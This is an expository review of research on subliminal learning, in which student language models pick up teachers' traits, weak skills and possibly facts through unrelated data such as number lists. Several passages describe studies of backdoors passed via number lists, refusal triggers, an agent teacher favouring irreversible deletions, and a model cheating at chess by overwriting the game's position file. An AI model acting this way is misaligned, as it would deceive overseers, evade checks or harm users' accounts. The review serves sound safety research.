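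The account also predicts which preferences will pass to a student. Under steering, Qwen never named four of the 16 animals as its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed through number lists.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. In their experiments on two other models, students of steered teachers learned something very close to the teacher's steering vector. Students of instructed teachers also acquired the preference, but their activations showed no such match, and an attempt to train a steering vector directly on an instructed teacher's numbers failed. Hadley and Gultepe calculated their vectors from requests to describe animals, while Blank and colleagues used the number requests themselves. This difference might explain the missing match, but not the failed training.

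Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything, and it does not seem to explain the digit experiment. They let a digit student adjust only its biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of input. Biases are that network's nearest equivalent of a steering vector. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, so the toy skill must have passed through changes that depend on the input. Dubiński and colleagues have tested steering vectors against skills in a language model (results in "Dispositions and skills: what has been shown to pass"). Researchers also disagree about whether the effect requires LoRA and particular training algorithms (see "Which other fine-tunes would absorb it").

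### Why sampled text needs so much data

Demonstrations with number lists typically use 10,000 examples or more. A smaller set may not contain enough information about the trait, or the information may be there but obscured by sampling. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*.

The researchers gave the teacher a known steering vector that made it favour an animal, then had it write number lists. They froze the student's weights and trained only a single added vector, which started at zero. This let them measure directly how closely the student's vector pointed in the teacher's direction. They compared training on the teacher's probabilities with training on sampled text, using the same number lists for both.

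The student recovered the teacher's direction almost perfectly from a few hundred lists when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities, but it remained well short of that when it was trained on sampled text, even with tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore contained enough information to identify the direction, but sampling made that information hard to extract.

In the "654" example, the teacher's probabilities show the difference between 7.8% and 8% in a single example. Estimating the 8% from sampled numbers, with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, would take about 74,000 samples. Real training combines faint evidence from many positions in the text, so it needs far fewer samples for each position, but small differences in probability are still hard to detect from samples.

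Sampling noise does most damage along the directions that barely show. Suppose the student trains on N sampled tokens, and the teacher's shift along a direction with sensitivity λ is δ. The part of the first step that points along this direction is proportional to λδ, plus a random error with a variance of about λ/N. To recover δ, training must in effect divide by λ, and it divides the error as well. The typical error in the recovered shift is therefore

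√(λ/N) ÷ λ = 1/√(λN).

In the two-weight model, 10,000 sampled tokens would leave a typical error of 0.01 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second. Reducing the second error to 0.01 would take a million tokens. In general, a direction with a hundredth of the sensitivity needs a hundred times as much data for the same precision.

This also explains why more training on the same text can't replace more text. With 500 number lists, the student's vector was closest to the teacher's after 100 steps. Further training amplified the noise, and by step 1,000 the vector's error, averaged over groups of directions, was almost three times that of a student that had learned nothing. With 8,000 lists, the vector kept improving for 880 steps. Fresh answers to the same 500 requests helped about as much as answers to new requests, as expected if the obstacle was noise rather than a lack of variety.

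Chen and colleagues caution that their analysis assumes small changes and a single vector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the model, and they leave open whether the same explanation applies to it.

### A vector and a body of knowledge

A steering vector is much simpler to pass on than a body of knowledge. It is a few thousand numbers, and the model adds the same ones to its activations whatever the question. This suits a preference or a persona, which can affect everything the model writes, including lists of numbers. Knowledge, however, requires different answers to different questions. Copper melts at 1,085°C and aluminium at 660°C, and adding the same vector each time could not supply both figures if the weights contained neither.

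A vector might be enough to bring out suppressed knowledge. But if filtering has kept the subject out of the weights, the student needs many separate changes, each linking a particular question to a particular answer.

Those changes probably have very little effect on number lists or everyday answers, because producing that text doesn't require the facts concerned. Their sensitivities would therefore be close to zero, though none of these experiments measured sensitivities for facts. If a fact's sensitivity were a millionth of a preference's, the student would need a million times as much sampled text to learn it equally precisely. Facts also need to be copied more accurately. A student with a rough copy of the cat vector still names cats more often, but one with a rough copy of a melting point may just give a wrong number. The rough copy could still help it choose between four options on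 a test.

Teaching a model a new subject gives it facts, but also makes it more likely to use the subject's vocabulary and to answer in a certain form. These broader changes probably affect unrelated outputs more than the facts do, so they should pass to a student model first. The student could then do somewhat better on a test of the subject without having learned any of the facts.

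## Dispositions and skills: what has been shown to pass

Two of the four experiments that Dubiński and colleagues reported in October 2026 test whether a skill can pass between language models through unrelated data. Interpreting the results requires distinguishing an improvement in skill from a change only in how the model answers.

### Telling dispositions, skills and facts apart

A disposition involves only behaviour the model could already carry out, so a good test is whether the model will do it when asked. Most chat models will praise owls or answer in French on request, so a model that starts doing either unasked has acquired a disposition rather than a new skill.

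Instructions can't make up for a missing skill, whereas a model that lacks a fact can usually answer once the fact is in the prompt, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did when they could read the abstract. Any test of a skill needs new cases, because a model could have memorised the answers to old ones.

Practice on some cases of a skill helps with other cases, but a model has to learn unconnected facts one at a time. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) compares learning such facts to collecting coupons. If a subject consists of n separate items and each training example shows one of them at random, seeing every item takes n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples on average, or about 7,500 examples for 1,000 items.

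Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate dispositions, which they call propensities, from capabilities in another way. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. They write the chance of success at a task that depends on a capability as

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

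σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Apart from a scaling factor, this is high only if θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Suppose a model that likes the colour red has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. As u goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first.

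An output format can look like a capability on a test. If answers must be four whole numbers separated by commas, a model that answers this way will outscore one that writes a paragraph, even if its numbers are guesses. But a format is a disposition, because a single instruction produces it and a model that answered every question with four numbers would be useless. Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn formats early and quickly, while the capability behind the answers takes longer. They recommend scoring only the answer itself, because an early jump in the score may reflect only the format.

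A conditional habit, such as answering in French whenever the question mentions a woman's name, is also a disposition. The model could already write French and recognise women's names, and it would follow the rule if told to. Such a habit should still be harder to pass on than a general preference for French, since the student also has to learn when to show it.

The hardest case is a weak ability that becomes stronger. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from using it successfully (performance). Training may improve performance by bringing out competence that the weights already held, which Donoway and colleagues call eliciting, or by building new competence, which they call teaching. Test scores alone may not distinguish the two, just as they may not distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge. If a model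 becomes more accurate on new cases and no instruction has the same effect, it is reasonable to say that its skill has improved. That doesn't show how much of the improvement had to come from the teacher.

### Dispositions that had already passed

By October 2026, the list of dispositions shown to pass between models was fairly long. Besides preferences for animals and trees, and harmful personas, it included preferences for actors and politicians, which van der Weijden and colleagues passed on through lists of numbers and, less effectively, chess moves. Dubiński and colleagues also cite earlier work on sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) and on answering in a particular language. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a student's harmful behaviour appeared mainly on the kind of task for which its teacher had learned it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe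 Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that act through software tools. Their teacher tended to choose irreversible actions, such as deleting an account when it could have suspended it. They trained students on its records of harmless tasks, after discarding every record that mentioned deletion or anything like it. The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model, although individual training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Part of this increase came from the form of the training data rather than from the teacher's habit. When the agents could look into a case before acting, the effect of the data's form vanished but the effect of the habit remained.

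Students in these experiments often acquire only an approximation of the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how training students on their output changed the probability of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, training on the output of a teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students picked up the subject of cats whether the teacher loved cats or hated them. This imprecision should damage a skill more than it damages a preference.

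### Predicting an arbitrary function

Dubiński and colleagues invented a task so that no language model could have seen it in pretraining. They built a tiny neural network with 420 randomly chosen weights. It takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two layers of 16 units and returns four numbers. To make the teacher, they trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another of Alibaba's open-weight models, on 50,000 examples to predict the network's outputs. There are about 104 million possible inputs, so memorising the examples would have helped little on the 3,000 new inputs in the test.

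Predicting the network is a skill, since the model has to compute answers to new cases. But it resembles factual knowledge in that it depends on information nobody could derive from general ability. Of the four traits in the paper, it is the closest to what a filtered model lacks.

The researchers scored the predictions by R², the proportion of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for:

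R² = 1 − Σ(prediction − correct answer)² ÷ Σ(average answer − correct answer)².

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. A tougher baseline is the weighted sum of the four inputs that best fits each output. It captures any straight-line relationship but misses the curves and interactions that make the network hard to predict.

The carrier data consisted of 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The researchers removed every item that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. One student trained on the sampled text. Another trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, after the researchers removed digits, number words and other task-related tokens. This student therefore couldn't learn from the probability the teacher gave to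 "seven", for example.

| Predictor | R² on new inputs | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none, for lack of valid answers | 0.1% |
| Best weighted sum of the inputs | 0.27 | does not apply |
| Teacher | 0.92 | not given |
| Student, probability training | 0.38 | 100% |
| Student, sampled-text training | 0.00 | 100% |

The student with access to probabilities learned part of the function and beat the weighted sum on three of the four outputs. Because the function is arbitrary, the student could only have learned that part from the teacher.

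The student trained on sampled text picked up a disposition to answer in the right format, but not the skill of predicting the function. Its predictions were off by 5.88 on average, slightly worse than the 5.46 it would have achieved by always giving the average answer. But all its answers were four whole numbers in the right format, which the untrained model managed on only three of the 3,000 inputs. Some of the formatting may have come directly from the carrier data, which was mostly comma-separated lists. The experiment has no control student trained on lists from the untrained model, which would show how much.

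The figure of 0.38 is also the best of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random networks, and the students trained on probabilities scored 0.21 and 0.25, just below the weighted sums' 0.27 and 0.26, although their teachers had done as well as the first teacher. All three students clearly did better than always giving the average answer, and all three beat the weighted sum on one output that it predicts badly. So something specific to each function passed every time, but only the first student beat the weighted sum overall.

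### Counting letters

Sampled text alone was enough to pass on the other skill, counting letters. In each question, the model sees 11 to 13 obscure English words and must reply with only the number of times a given letter occurs in them. The answer is always between 0 and 10 in the main test, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The untrained Qwen model got 27.3% right, so it had some ability but was very unreliable.

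Training on 39,600 examples with correct answers raised the teacher's accuracy to 97.6%. The teacher then answered Alpaca instructions, and the researchers removed everything about counting letters or spelling, leaving 11,000 answers. A fresh copy of the base model trained on these answers scored 44.1%, averaged over three training runs. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same 11,000 instructions scored 26.6%, so practice at answering everyday questions doesn't explain the gain.

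The researchers then restricted LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention layers, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. The new teacher was slightly worse, at 95.2%, but its student reached 59.8%.

The first student gained 16.8 percentage points and its teacher gained 70.3, so the student acquired about 24% of the teacher's gain. The second student gained 32.5 points and its teacher gained 67.9, a share of about 48%. The lower figure is the better guide to what other people's fine-tunes might absorb, since Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that restricting LoRA to the attention layers is not standard practice. The share doesn't account for how good the teacher was, so a student could absorb half of a worthless gain. It also treats each percentage point as equally hard to acquire.

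### Strengthening a weak skill and supplying an absent one

Sampled text passed on letter counting but not the random function. The experiments differ in several ways, including the carrier data, but a likely reason for the different results is that the base model could already count letters to some extent.

Donoway and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a model has to take in from its training data. Suppose a model trains on n examples one after another. Let ℓᵢ be its error on example i just before training on it, and let L be the finished model's average error on new examples. The excess description length is

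EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL.

If each error is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, the result is in bits. It measures how much information the model absorbed that also helps with new examples. When the answers are random, the result is about zero however long training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps with new examples.

*Bits That Count* used this measure and found that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example elicited a large part of what a model could do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

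This matters for subliminal learning because sampled text transmits a faint and noisy signal. That signal might make a model use an existing ability more reliably but be far too weak to convey an unfamiliar function. Letter counting doesn't look like a purely dormant ability, though. The teacher trained on tens of thousands of examples, and putting a few solved examples in the untrained model's prompt made it worse at the task. The signal probably did something in between making the student use an existing ability more reliably and teaching it a new one.

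For a model trained on filtered data, the risk depends on which parts of a hazardous subject it already partly knows. If the filter missed some of the hazardous material, the model might have more partial knowledge for an innocuous-looking dataset to strengthen.

### Prompts and steering vectors as substitutes

If a system prompt could produce the same improvement, the students would have acquired only a disposition. Dubiński and colleagues tried a range of prompts on the untrained model. The best prompt for letter counting, an instruction to scan the text silently and keep a running tally, raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%.

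Other prompts warned that models tend to undercount, or told the model not to guess low. These are useful checks because a student could score better by giving higher numbers without counting more carefully. None of the prompts came close to 44.1%. This makes a habit of guessing higher a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since an instruction may not shift the guesses by the right amount.

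For the random function, prompting the model led to larger errors than always giving the average answer. Given a full description of the network's design, but not its weights, the model's predictions were off by 12.3 on average. With 128 solved examples in the prompt, the error fell to 5.59. The student's error was 3.73.

Steering vectors were a stronger alternative. Blank and colleagues had argued that a student in a typical subliminal-learning experiment mainly learns a single vector, which was the best theoretical reason to think that only dispositions could pass. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained a 2,048-entry vector directly on each task, with the correct answers. They added it to the untrained model at one layer, using the same vector for every question in that task.

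| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random function, ordinary inputs (R²) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random function, inputs shifted by a half (R²) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Random function, inputs written as words (R²) | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counting, answers from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 44.1% or 59.8% |
| Letter counting, answers from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The last row is for the student with attention-only LoRA. The untrained model got 0.1% of those questions right, and the teacher had never trained on counts above 10.

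On ordinary inputs, one vector did as well as the student at a task the base could not do at all. This is surprising because the vector contains no answers. It presumably changes how later layers combine the input numbers, and those layers can respond differently to different inputs. If so, the base could already combine numbers in some way, and part of the R² of 0.38 came from redirecting that ability. The base certainly lacked the function, but the student may have needed to learn less to reach that score than the phrase "a novel capability" suggests.

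The student's advantage appeared on unfamiliar inputs. It kept more of its accuracy on inputs halfway between whole numbers, and it could sometimes count past ten. Something more general than the vector's shortcut seems to have passed to the student. But these remainders are small. An R² of 0.29 is barely above the weighted sum's 0.27, and 0.16 is below it.

The comparison was also uneven. The vector had the advantage of being trained on correct answers, which the student never saw. But the student could change many layers and the vector only one, so a set of vectors at several layers might have matched the student. Dubiński and colleagues conclude only that steering vectors may explain some subliminal transfer and that a single-layer vector does not reproduce all of it.

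### A hidden rule and a habit of cheating

The remaining experiments concerned dispositions more complex than a favourite animal. In one, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. A hidden rule like this, in which a trigger sets off a particular behaviour, is called a backdoor. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names. They then wrote number lists, which contained neither names nor French.

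Three students trained on the teachers' probabilities for about 90,000 selected lists. On average, they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, though individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. They never answered in French on prompts with men's names or no names. For women's names that the teachers had not trained on, the average was 20.2%.

The student needed far more data to learn the rule from sampled text. The experiment used 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many as before, and the student first answered a prompt containing a woman's name in French only after about 3.4 million. The rate of such answers reached 17.0% but had dropped to 8.5% by the last measurement. The factor of 50 is only a rough guide to how much more data sampling requires, because the experiment had a single student, and its teacher followed the rule because of a steering vector rather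 than fine-tuning. The result still fits the finding of Chen and colleagues that sampling noise, rather than missing information, makes subliminal learning slow.

Earlier attempts to pass on a trigger had failed. In an informal experiment, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, a teacher talked about owls only when a prompt began with the word "mango". Its students mentioned owls slightly more often than the baseline models did, even without the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues likewise found that backdoors for refusing requests hardly passed through sampled text. Both experiments used far fewer than 4.5 million examples.

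The LoRA settings mattered at least as much as the data. When Dubiński and colleagues applied adapters to all the main layers instead of only the attention layers, keeping the rank the same, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. Their results suggest that this backdoor passes less well as the number of trainable weights grows.

In the last experiment, the model played chess against a computer opponent it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the position. The researchers tuned a steering vector that made Qwen3.6-27B cheat in nearly every game, and had the steered model write 100,000 number lists. Three students trained on its probabilities for those lists. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average and won 43.2%. The untrained model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers with random steering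 vectors, tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't in itself make a model cheat. With 64 games per student, each student's rate is uncertain by about plus or minus six percentage points.

Successful cheating takes some skill with files and commands. But the untrained model already sometimes tried to cheat, and the students mainly became more inclined to do so. Cheating is therefore a disposition here, even though it looks more alarming than counting letters.

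All four traits can be compared by the share of the teacher's gain that the student acquired. For the random function, the base model gave almost no valid answers, so the score for always giving the average answer is used as its baseline.

| Trait | Kind | Training | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, three networks | Absent skill | Probabilities | 23%, 27% and 41% |
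| Random function, one network | Absent skill | Sampled text | 0% |
| Letter counting, ordinary LoRA | Weak skill | Sampled text | 24% |
| Letter counting, attention-only LoRA | Weak skill | Sampled text | 48% |
| French after a woman's name | Disposition | Probabilities | 25% |
| Cheating at chess | Disposition | Probabilities | about 53% |

The scores measure different things, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the dispositions did not pass more completely than the skills did. Transfer seems to have depended more on what the base model could already do, and on whether the student was trained on probabilities, than on whether a trait counts as a disposition or a skill.

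### The claim that only dispositions pass

This claim is now false as a general rule. Letter counting is a skill, and the student got better at it on new cases by learning from ordinary text unrelated to counting. An instruction could not produce the same improvement in the untrained model.

In these experiments, sampled text passed on dispositions and strengthened a weak skill, but it did not give a language model a skill it lacked entirely. The only experiments that transferred a missing skill used the teacher's probabilities, which an ordinary published dataset does not contain.

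Even the narrower claim rests on little evidence. One student failed to learn one function from 260,000 examples of sampled text. The French backdoor appeared only once the dataset was 50 times larger. The same increase here would require 13 million examples, and Dubiński and colleagues report no attempt at that scale. They describe their results as an existence proof from deliberately artificial tasks, and say they do not know why transfer was strong in some settings and weak in others. They add that the larger, more varied datasets companies use for distillation might strengthen the effect, but they did not test this.

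The random function is the more informative of the two skills for the second premise of the feared scenario, because a filtered model is meant to lack its subject rather than be unreliable at it. But the function is easier for a student to learn than a technical subject would be. It is mostly smooth, so a rough version gets partial credit on every input, while a rough copy of a fact seldom gets any.

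## Factual knowledge: early evidence and its weaknesses

Filtering mainly removes facts, and a hazardous capability would need a great many of them. The letter-counting result is little evidence of whether facts can pass through unrelated data. Mansurov and colleagues tested this with exam questions and reported that knowledge tied to the questions had passed to student models even through lists of numbers, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

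### Exam questions and number lists

The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice science questions. GPQA has graduate-level questions that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. ARC-Challenge has difficult questions from school exams. They made a teacher by fine-tuning a small model on questions from one set, training it only to give the letter of the right option.

One teacher was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the other was a model from Google's Gemma family with about 4 billion. Each had two students, a fresh copy of the model it came from and a smaller model from the same family. Each teacher wrote 3,000 number lists and answered 3,000 everyday questions. The students trained on one of these two datasets, using either the sampled text or the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens, for a total of four combinations. None of the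 data contained an exam question, an option or an answer letter.

On Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, the four students averaged 26.3% before training, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on sampled number lists raised the average to 29.4%, and training on sampled everyday answers raised it to 31.1%. With probability training, the averages were 28.2% for number lists and 31.1% for everyday answers. On ARC, where the students started at an average of 72.7%, the gains ranged from 1.9 to 3.2 points.

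Training on any tidy dataset might slightly improve a small model, so the researchers ran a control. They had the original Qwen model, without the exam training, produce the same kinds of data, and trained the smaller Qwen student on them. Before any training, this student scored 26.3% on GPQA Diamond and 50.0% on ARC.

| Test | Carrier data | Training | Clean teacher's student | Exam-trained teacher's student | Difference in questions |
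|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Numbers | Sampled text | 28.3% | 29.8% | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Numbers | Probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Everyday answers | Sampled text | 26.3% | 31.3% | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | Everyday answers | Probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 8 |
| ARC | Numbers | Sampled text | 47.4% | 56.3% | 104 |
| ARC | Numbers | Probabilities | 52.0% | 55.5% | 41 |
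| ARC | Everyday answers | Sampled text | 49.2% | 57.3% | 94 |
| ARC | Everyday answers | Probabilities | 49.0% | 56.7% | 90 |

### How much of the gain could be chance

The student trained on number lists sampled from the exam-trained teacher gained seven questions over its starting score, and the clean teacher's student gained four. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came without any exam training. The first student finished three questions ahead, a difference of 1.5 percentage points on the 198-question exam. That is smaller than the standard error of either score, which is about 3.3 points for a score near 30%. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model with probability p of answering each of n questions correctly.

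The ten-question lead with everyday answers looks better but is still hard to distinguish from luck. Both students took the same test, so the lead depends only on the questions that exactly one of them got right. If there are D such questions, chance typically moves the lead by about √D. A lead of ten is at least twice that only if D is 25 or less. If the students' right answers were unrelated to each other, which is plausible when scores are so close to guessing, D would be about 81 and chance would typically move the lead by about nine.

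Chance in the choice of questions cannot explain the ARC results. The test has 1,172 questions, so the standard error of each score is only about 1.5 points, and the largest gap is 8.9. But only 6.3 points of that gap are a gain by the exam-trained teacher's student over the untrained model. The other 2.6 arose because the clean teacher's student fell below its starting score.

The researchers ran each combination once, with a single random seed, so they could not measure how much scores vary between runs. In the control, two students trained on the same number lists from the same clean teacher, one on the text and one on the probabilities, finished 4.5 points apart on ARC, so a difference of a few points may have nothing to do with exams. Still, all four ARC gaps favour the exam-trained teacher, and three are about eight points or more, so the exam training probably affected the students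 in some way.

### What the exam training taught

The ARC gain is unlikely to consist of stored facts, because the teachers trained on 1,119 ARC questions and the test used different ones. Training to output a letter raised the Qwen teacher's test score from 73.7% to 80.6%, presumably by helping it apply what it already knew. Its students may have learned some of the same skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

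The scoring method picks the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability, so a student can't raise its score just by learning to reply in the right format. Subtler format effects are still possible. For example, a weak model may be biased towards "A" whatever the question, and losing that bias would raise its score without adding any factual knowledge.

GPQA is the better test of stored information because the teachers trained on 448 of its questions, including all of the Diamond subset. This overlap would normally be a flaw, but here it means the Qwen teacher's 56.6% on Diamond reflects memorised answers. The researchers shuffled the options between training and testing, so the teacher had to remember the content of each answer, not just its letter. If this teacher's students improved by more than exam technique could explain, some memorised answers would have passed to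 them.

The students' gains were small compared with their teachers'. The full-sized Qwen student, trained on sampled number lists, acquired about 44% of its teacher's gain on ARC but only 9% on GPQA. The full-sized Gemma student acquired 6% on GPQA. On ARC, the Gemma teacher scored slightly worse than the model it came from, so it had no gain to pass on. These results are consistent with general exam technique passing more easily than memorised answers, although neither student had a control. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering made a 12-point difference on the harder questions, and recovering 6% to 9% of that would restore about one point.

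Mansurov and colleagues left out the control for full-sized students because the clean teacher and the student would have had identical weights. But that comparison is still informative when the student trains on sampled text, and both the owl and letter-counting experiments included it to measure the effect of training on a model's own output. The control they did run used a student of a different size from its teacher, and therefore a different base. Subliminal learning usually needs a shared base, so the only controlled gains appeared where it would be least expected. The exam training may have changed the teacher's output in some way that helps any small model, whatever its starting weights.

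Two other features of the results would be surprising if a hidden signal caused the gains. In other experiments, students learned a teacher's traits more readily from probabilities than from sampled text, but here training on probabilities did no better on average and did worse with number lists. The researchers also fine-tuned all of the students' weights on only 3,000 lists. When Feng and colleagues did this with 25,800 lists, their student barely acquired even a liking for cats.

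A better experiment would train the teacher on a random half of an exam and test the student on both halves. Exam technique should raise the student's scores on both halves equally, while memorised answers should raise them only on the half the teacher was trained on.

### Refusal backdoors

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the invented word "BadMagic" or the number 86465. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of such requests. Students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of them on average, slightly less than untrained models did (2.2%). Training on probabilities raised the average to 20.5%. One Gemma student reached 85.5%, with everyday answers as carrier data and three common words as the trigger. The researchers had picked those words because they were frequent in the everyday data, which may have helped.

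They suggest that exam training changes a teacher's output almost everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. A stored fact is conditional too, since a model should give the melting point of copper when someone asks about copper and hardly ever otherwise. A thousand facts amount to a thousand such rules. If so, facts should transfer from teacher to student about as poorly as a backdoor does, and the exam gains would have to come from something broader than facts.

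The failure may be due only to too little data. Dubiński and colleagues passed on the French backdoor through sampled number lists, but it first appeared after about 3.4 million examples, more than a thousand times as many as this experiment used.

### Recovering memorised data that nobody stated

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, separated memory from general ability much more cleanly. They trained teacher models on random inputs with randomly chosen labels, which the teachers could only memorise. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for some of those inputs and tested it on the others. Knowing some random labels doesn't help predict the rest, so any accuracy above chance must come from the teacher's memory.

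The students did succeed, and the simplest case shows why. Suppose a teacher multiplies each of 1,600 input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines which of two labels the teacher gives, and its size determines how confident the teacher is. A student that sees the exact probability can work out the total, so it gets one equation in 1,600 unknown weights from each example. If the teacher memorises 2,400 random examples and the student sees its probabilities for 1,920 of them, the student has more equations than unknowns. It can then solve for every weight and reproduce the teacher's labels for the remaining 480.

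In general, let n be the number of memorised examples, d the number of weights and ρ the fraction that the student sees. The student needs at least d equations, and a teacher of this kind can memorise only about 2d random labels, so full recovery requires

1/ρ ≤ n/d ≤ 2.

With fewer examples, the student recovers some of the held-out labels. A student given labels without probabilities learns only the sign of each total and does no better than guessing on the rest.

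The researchers found similar effects in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained one teacher to memorise 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums in a special arithmetic, and stopped before it learned the general rule. Students trained on enough of the teacher's probabilities correctly answered memorised sums that they had never been shown. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen, so they had copied what it had memorised without learning the rule.

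In another test, GPT-2 memorised one of 1,000 random labels for each of 6,000 short number sequences. Student models trained on its probabilities for 20% of the sequences labelled 21% of the others correctly. This rose to 52% for students trained on half of the sequences and 65% for those trained on 80%. Random guessing would get 0.1%.

So a student can acquire arbitrary facts that its training data never states. But these students had two advantages that someone training a model on a published dataset would lack.

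One was access to probabilities, which the researchers had also flattened. A network scores each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores first by a number called the temperature makes the probabilities more even if that number is above 1. Suppose a teacher's scores for three answers are 10, 0 and −2. At the usual temperature of 1, the first answer gets 99.995% of the probability, so sampled text would show one of the wrong answers about once in 20,000 draws. At 20, the temperature in the GPT-2 test, the three get 46%, 28% and 26%, and the relation between the two wrong answers becomes easy to learn. When the researchers used a very low temperature, the transfer of memories disappeared.

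The students also had the advantage of training on questions of the same kind as the test, from the same memorised set. The researchers did not try to recover the labels from the teacher's output on an unrelated subject. Their models were also small, and the teachers had memorised a single set of examples, whereas a hazardous subject would be a tiny part of what a language model knows.

### Invented facts in language models

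*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports a newer test with invented facts. Each fact was a table assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. Some teachers learned five tables that their students lacked, and others learned to combine known tables in a new order. The students wrote their own answers, which were corrected token by token using the teacher's probabilities. Across four models, students taught the skill solved 79% of new problems, but students taught the new tables correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about them.

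The training objective caused much of this difference. The usual objective for this method weights each error by the student's own probabilities, so a student that gives almost no probability to the right digit receives almost no correction. When Tang and Yang weighted errors by the teacher's probabilities instead, accuracy on the new tables rose to 54% in one model and 94% in another. Training on sampled text also weights errors by the teacher's probabilities on average, so the poor result with the usual objective doesn't show that facts cannot pass through published text. However, the training prompts contained questions about the same tables used in the test, and carrier data by definition would not include such questions.

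The experiment also gives a reason not to generalise from letter counting to factual knowledge. The facts and the skill changed the students' weights in almost perpendicular directions, scoring between 0.004 and 0.046 on a scale where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is the same direction. A student could therefore copy the part of a teacher's weight change that holds a skill and get almost none of the part that holds facts.

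A teacher model that is unsure of its facts also teaches them poorly, even when the training text states them. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text, with and without a teacher's probabilities. Adding the probabilities improved the model's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts. The facts it still lacked at that stage were mostly ones the teacher was unsure about, and for the most uncertain of these, the teacher's probabilities roughly halved the training signal towards the right answer. Someone who had only partly restored a model's knowledge of a missing subject would presumably have a similarly unsure teacher.

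Information about a teacher's own behaviour may pass to students more easily. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that students trained on everyday answers could often describe a habit researchers had given the teacher.

### The argument from direct retraining

The experiments on filtered models suggest an argument against the scenario. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, and the models still lagged behind an unfiltered one, even though the papers contain many of the facts in explicit form. Ten thousand number lists contain perhaps half a million tokens and none of those facts. If so much explicit text restores the facts only in part, it is hard to see how unrelated text could restore them at all.

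The reply is that a student copies a shift in weights, so it doesn't need sentences that state the facts. Training on papers takes many tokens because the weight changes that store the facts have to be found by trial and error. The teacher has already been through this process, and its student only has to make the same changes. The amount of data needed to train the teacher therefore doesn't determine how much is needed to copy it. Behrens and Zdeborová's results support this reply, since their students recovered facts that no training example had stated. The figure of 305 million tokens also overstates how much text was needed to learn the tested facts, because most of that text was unrelated to the test questions.

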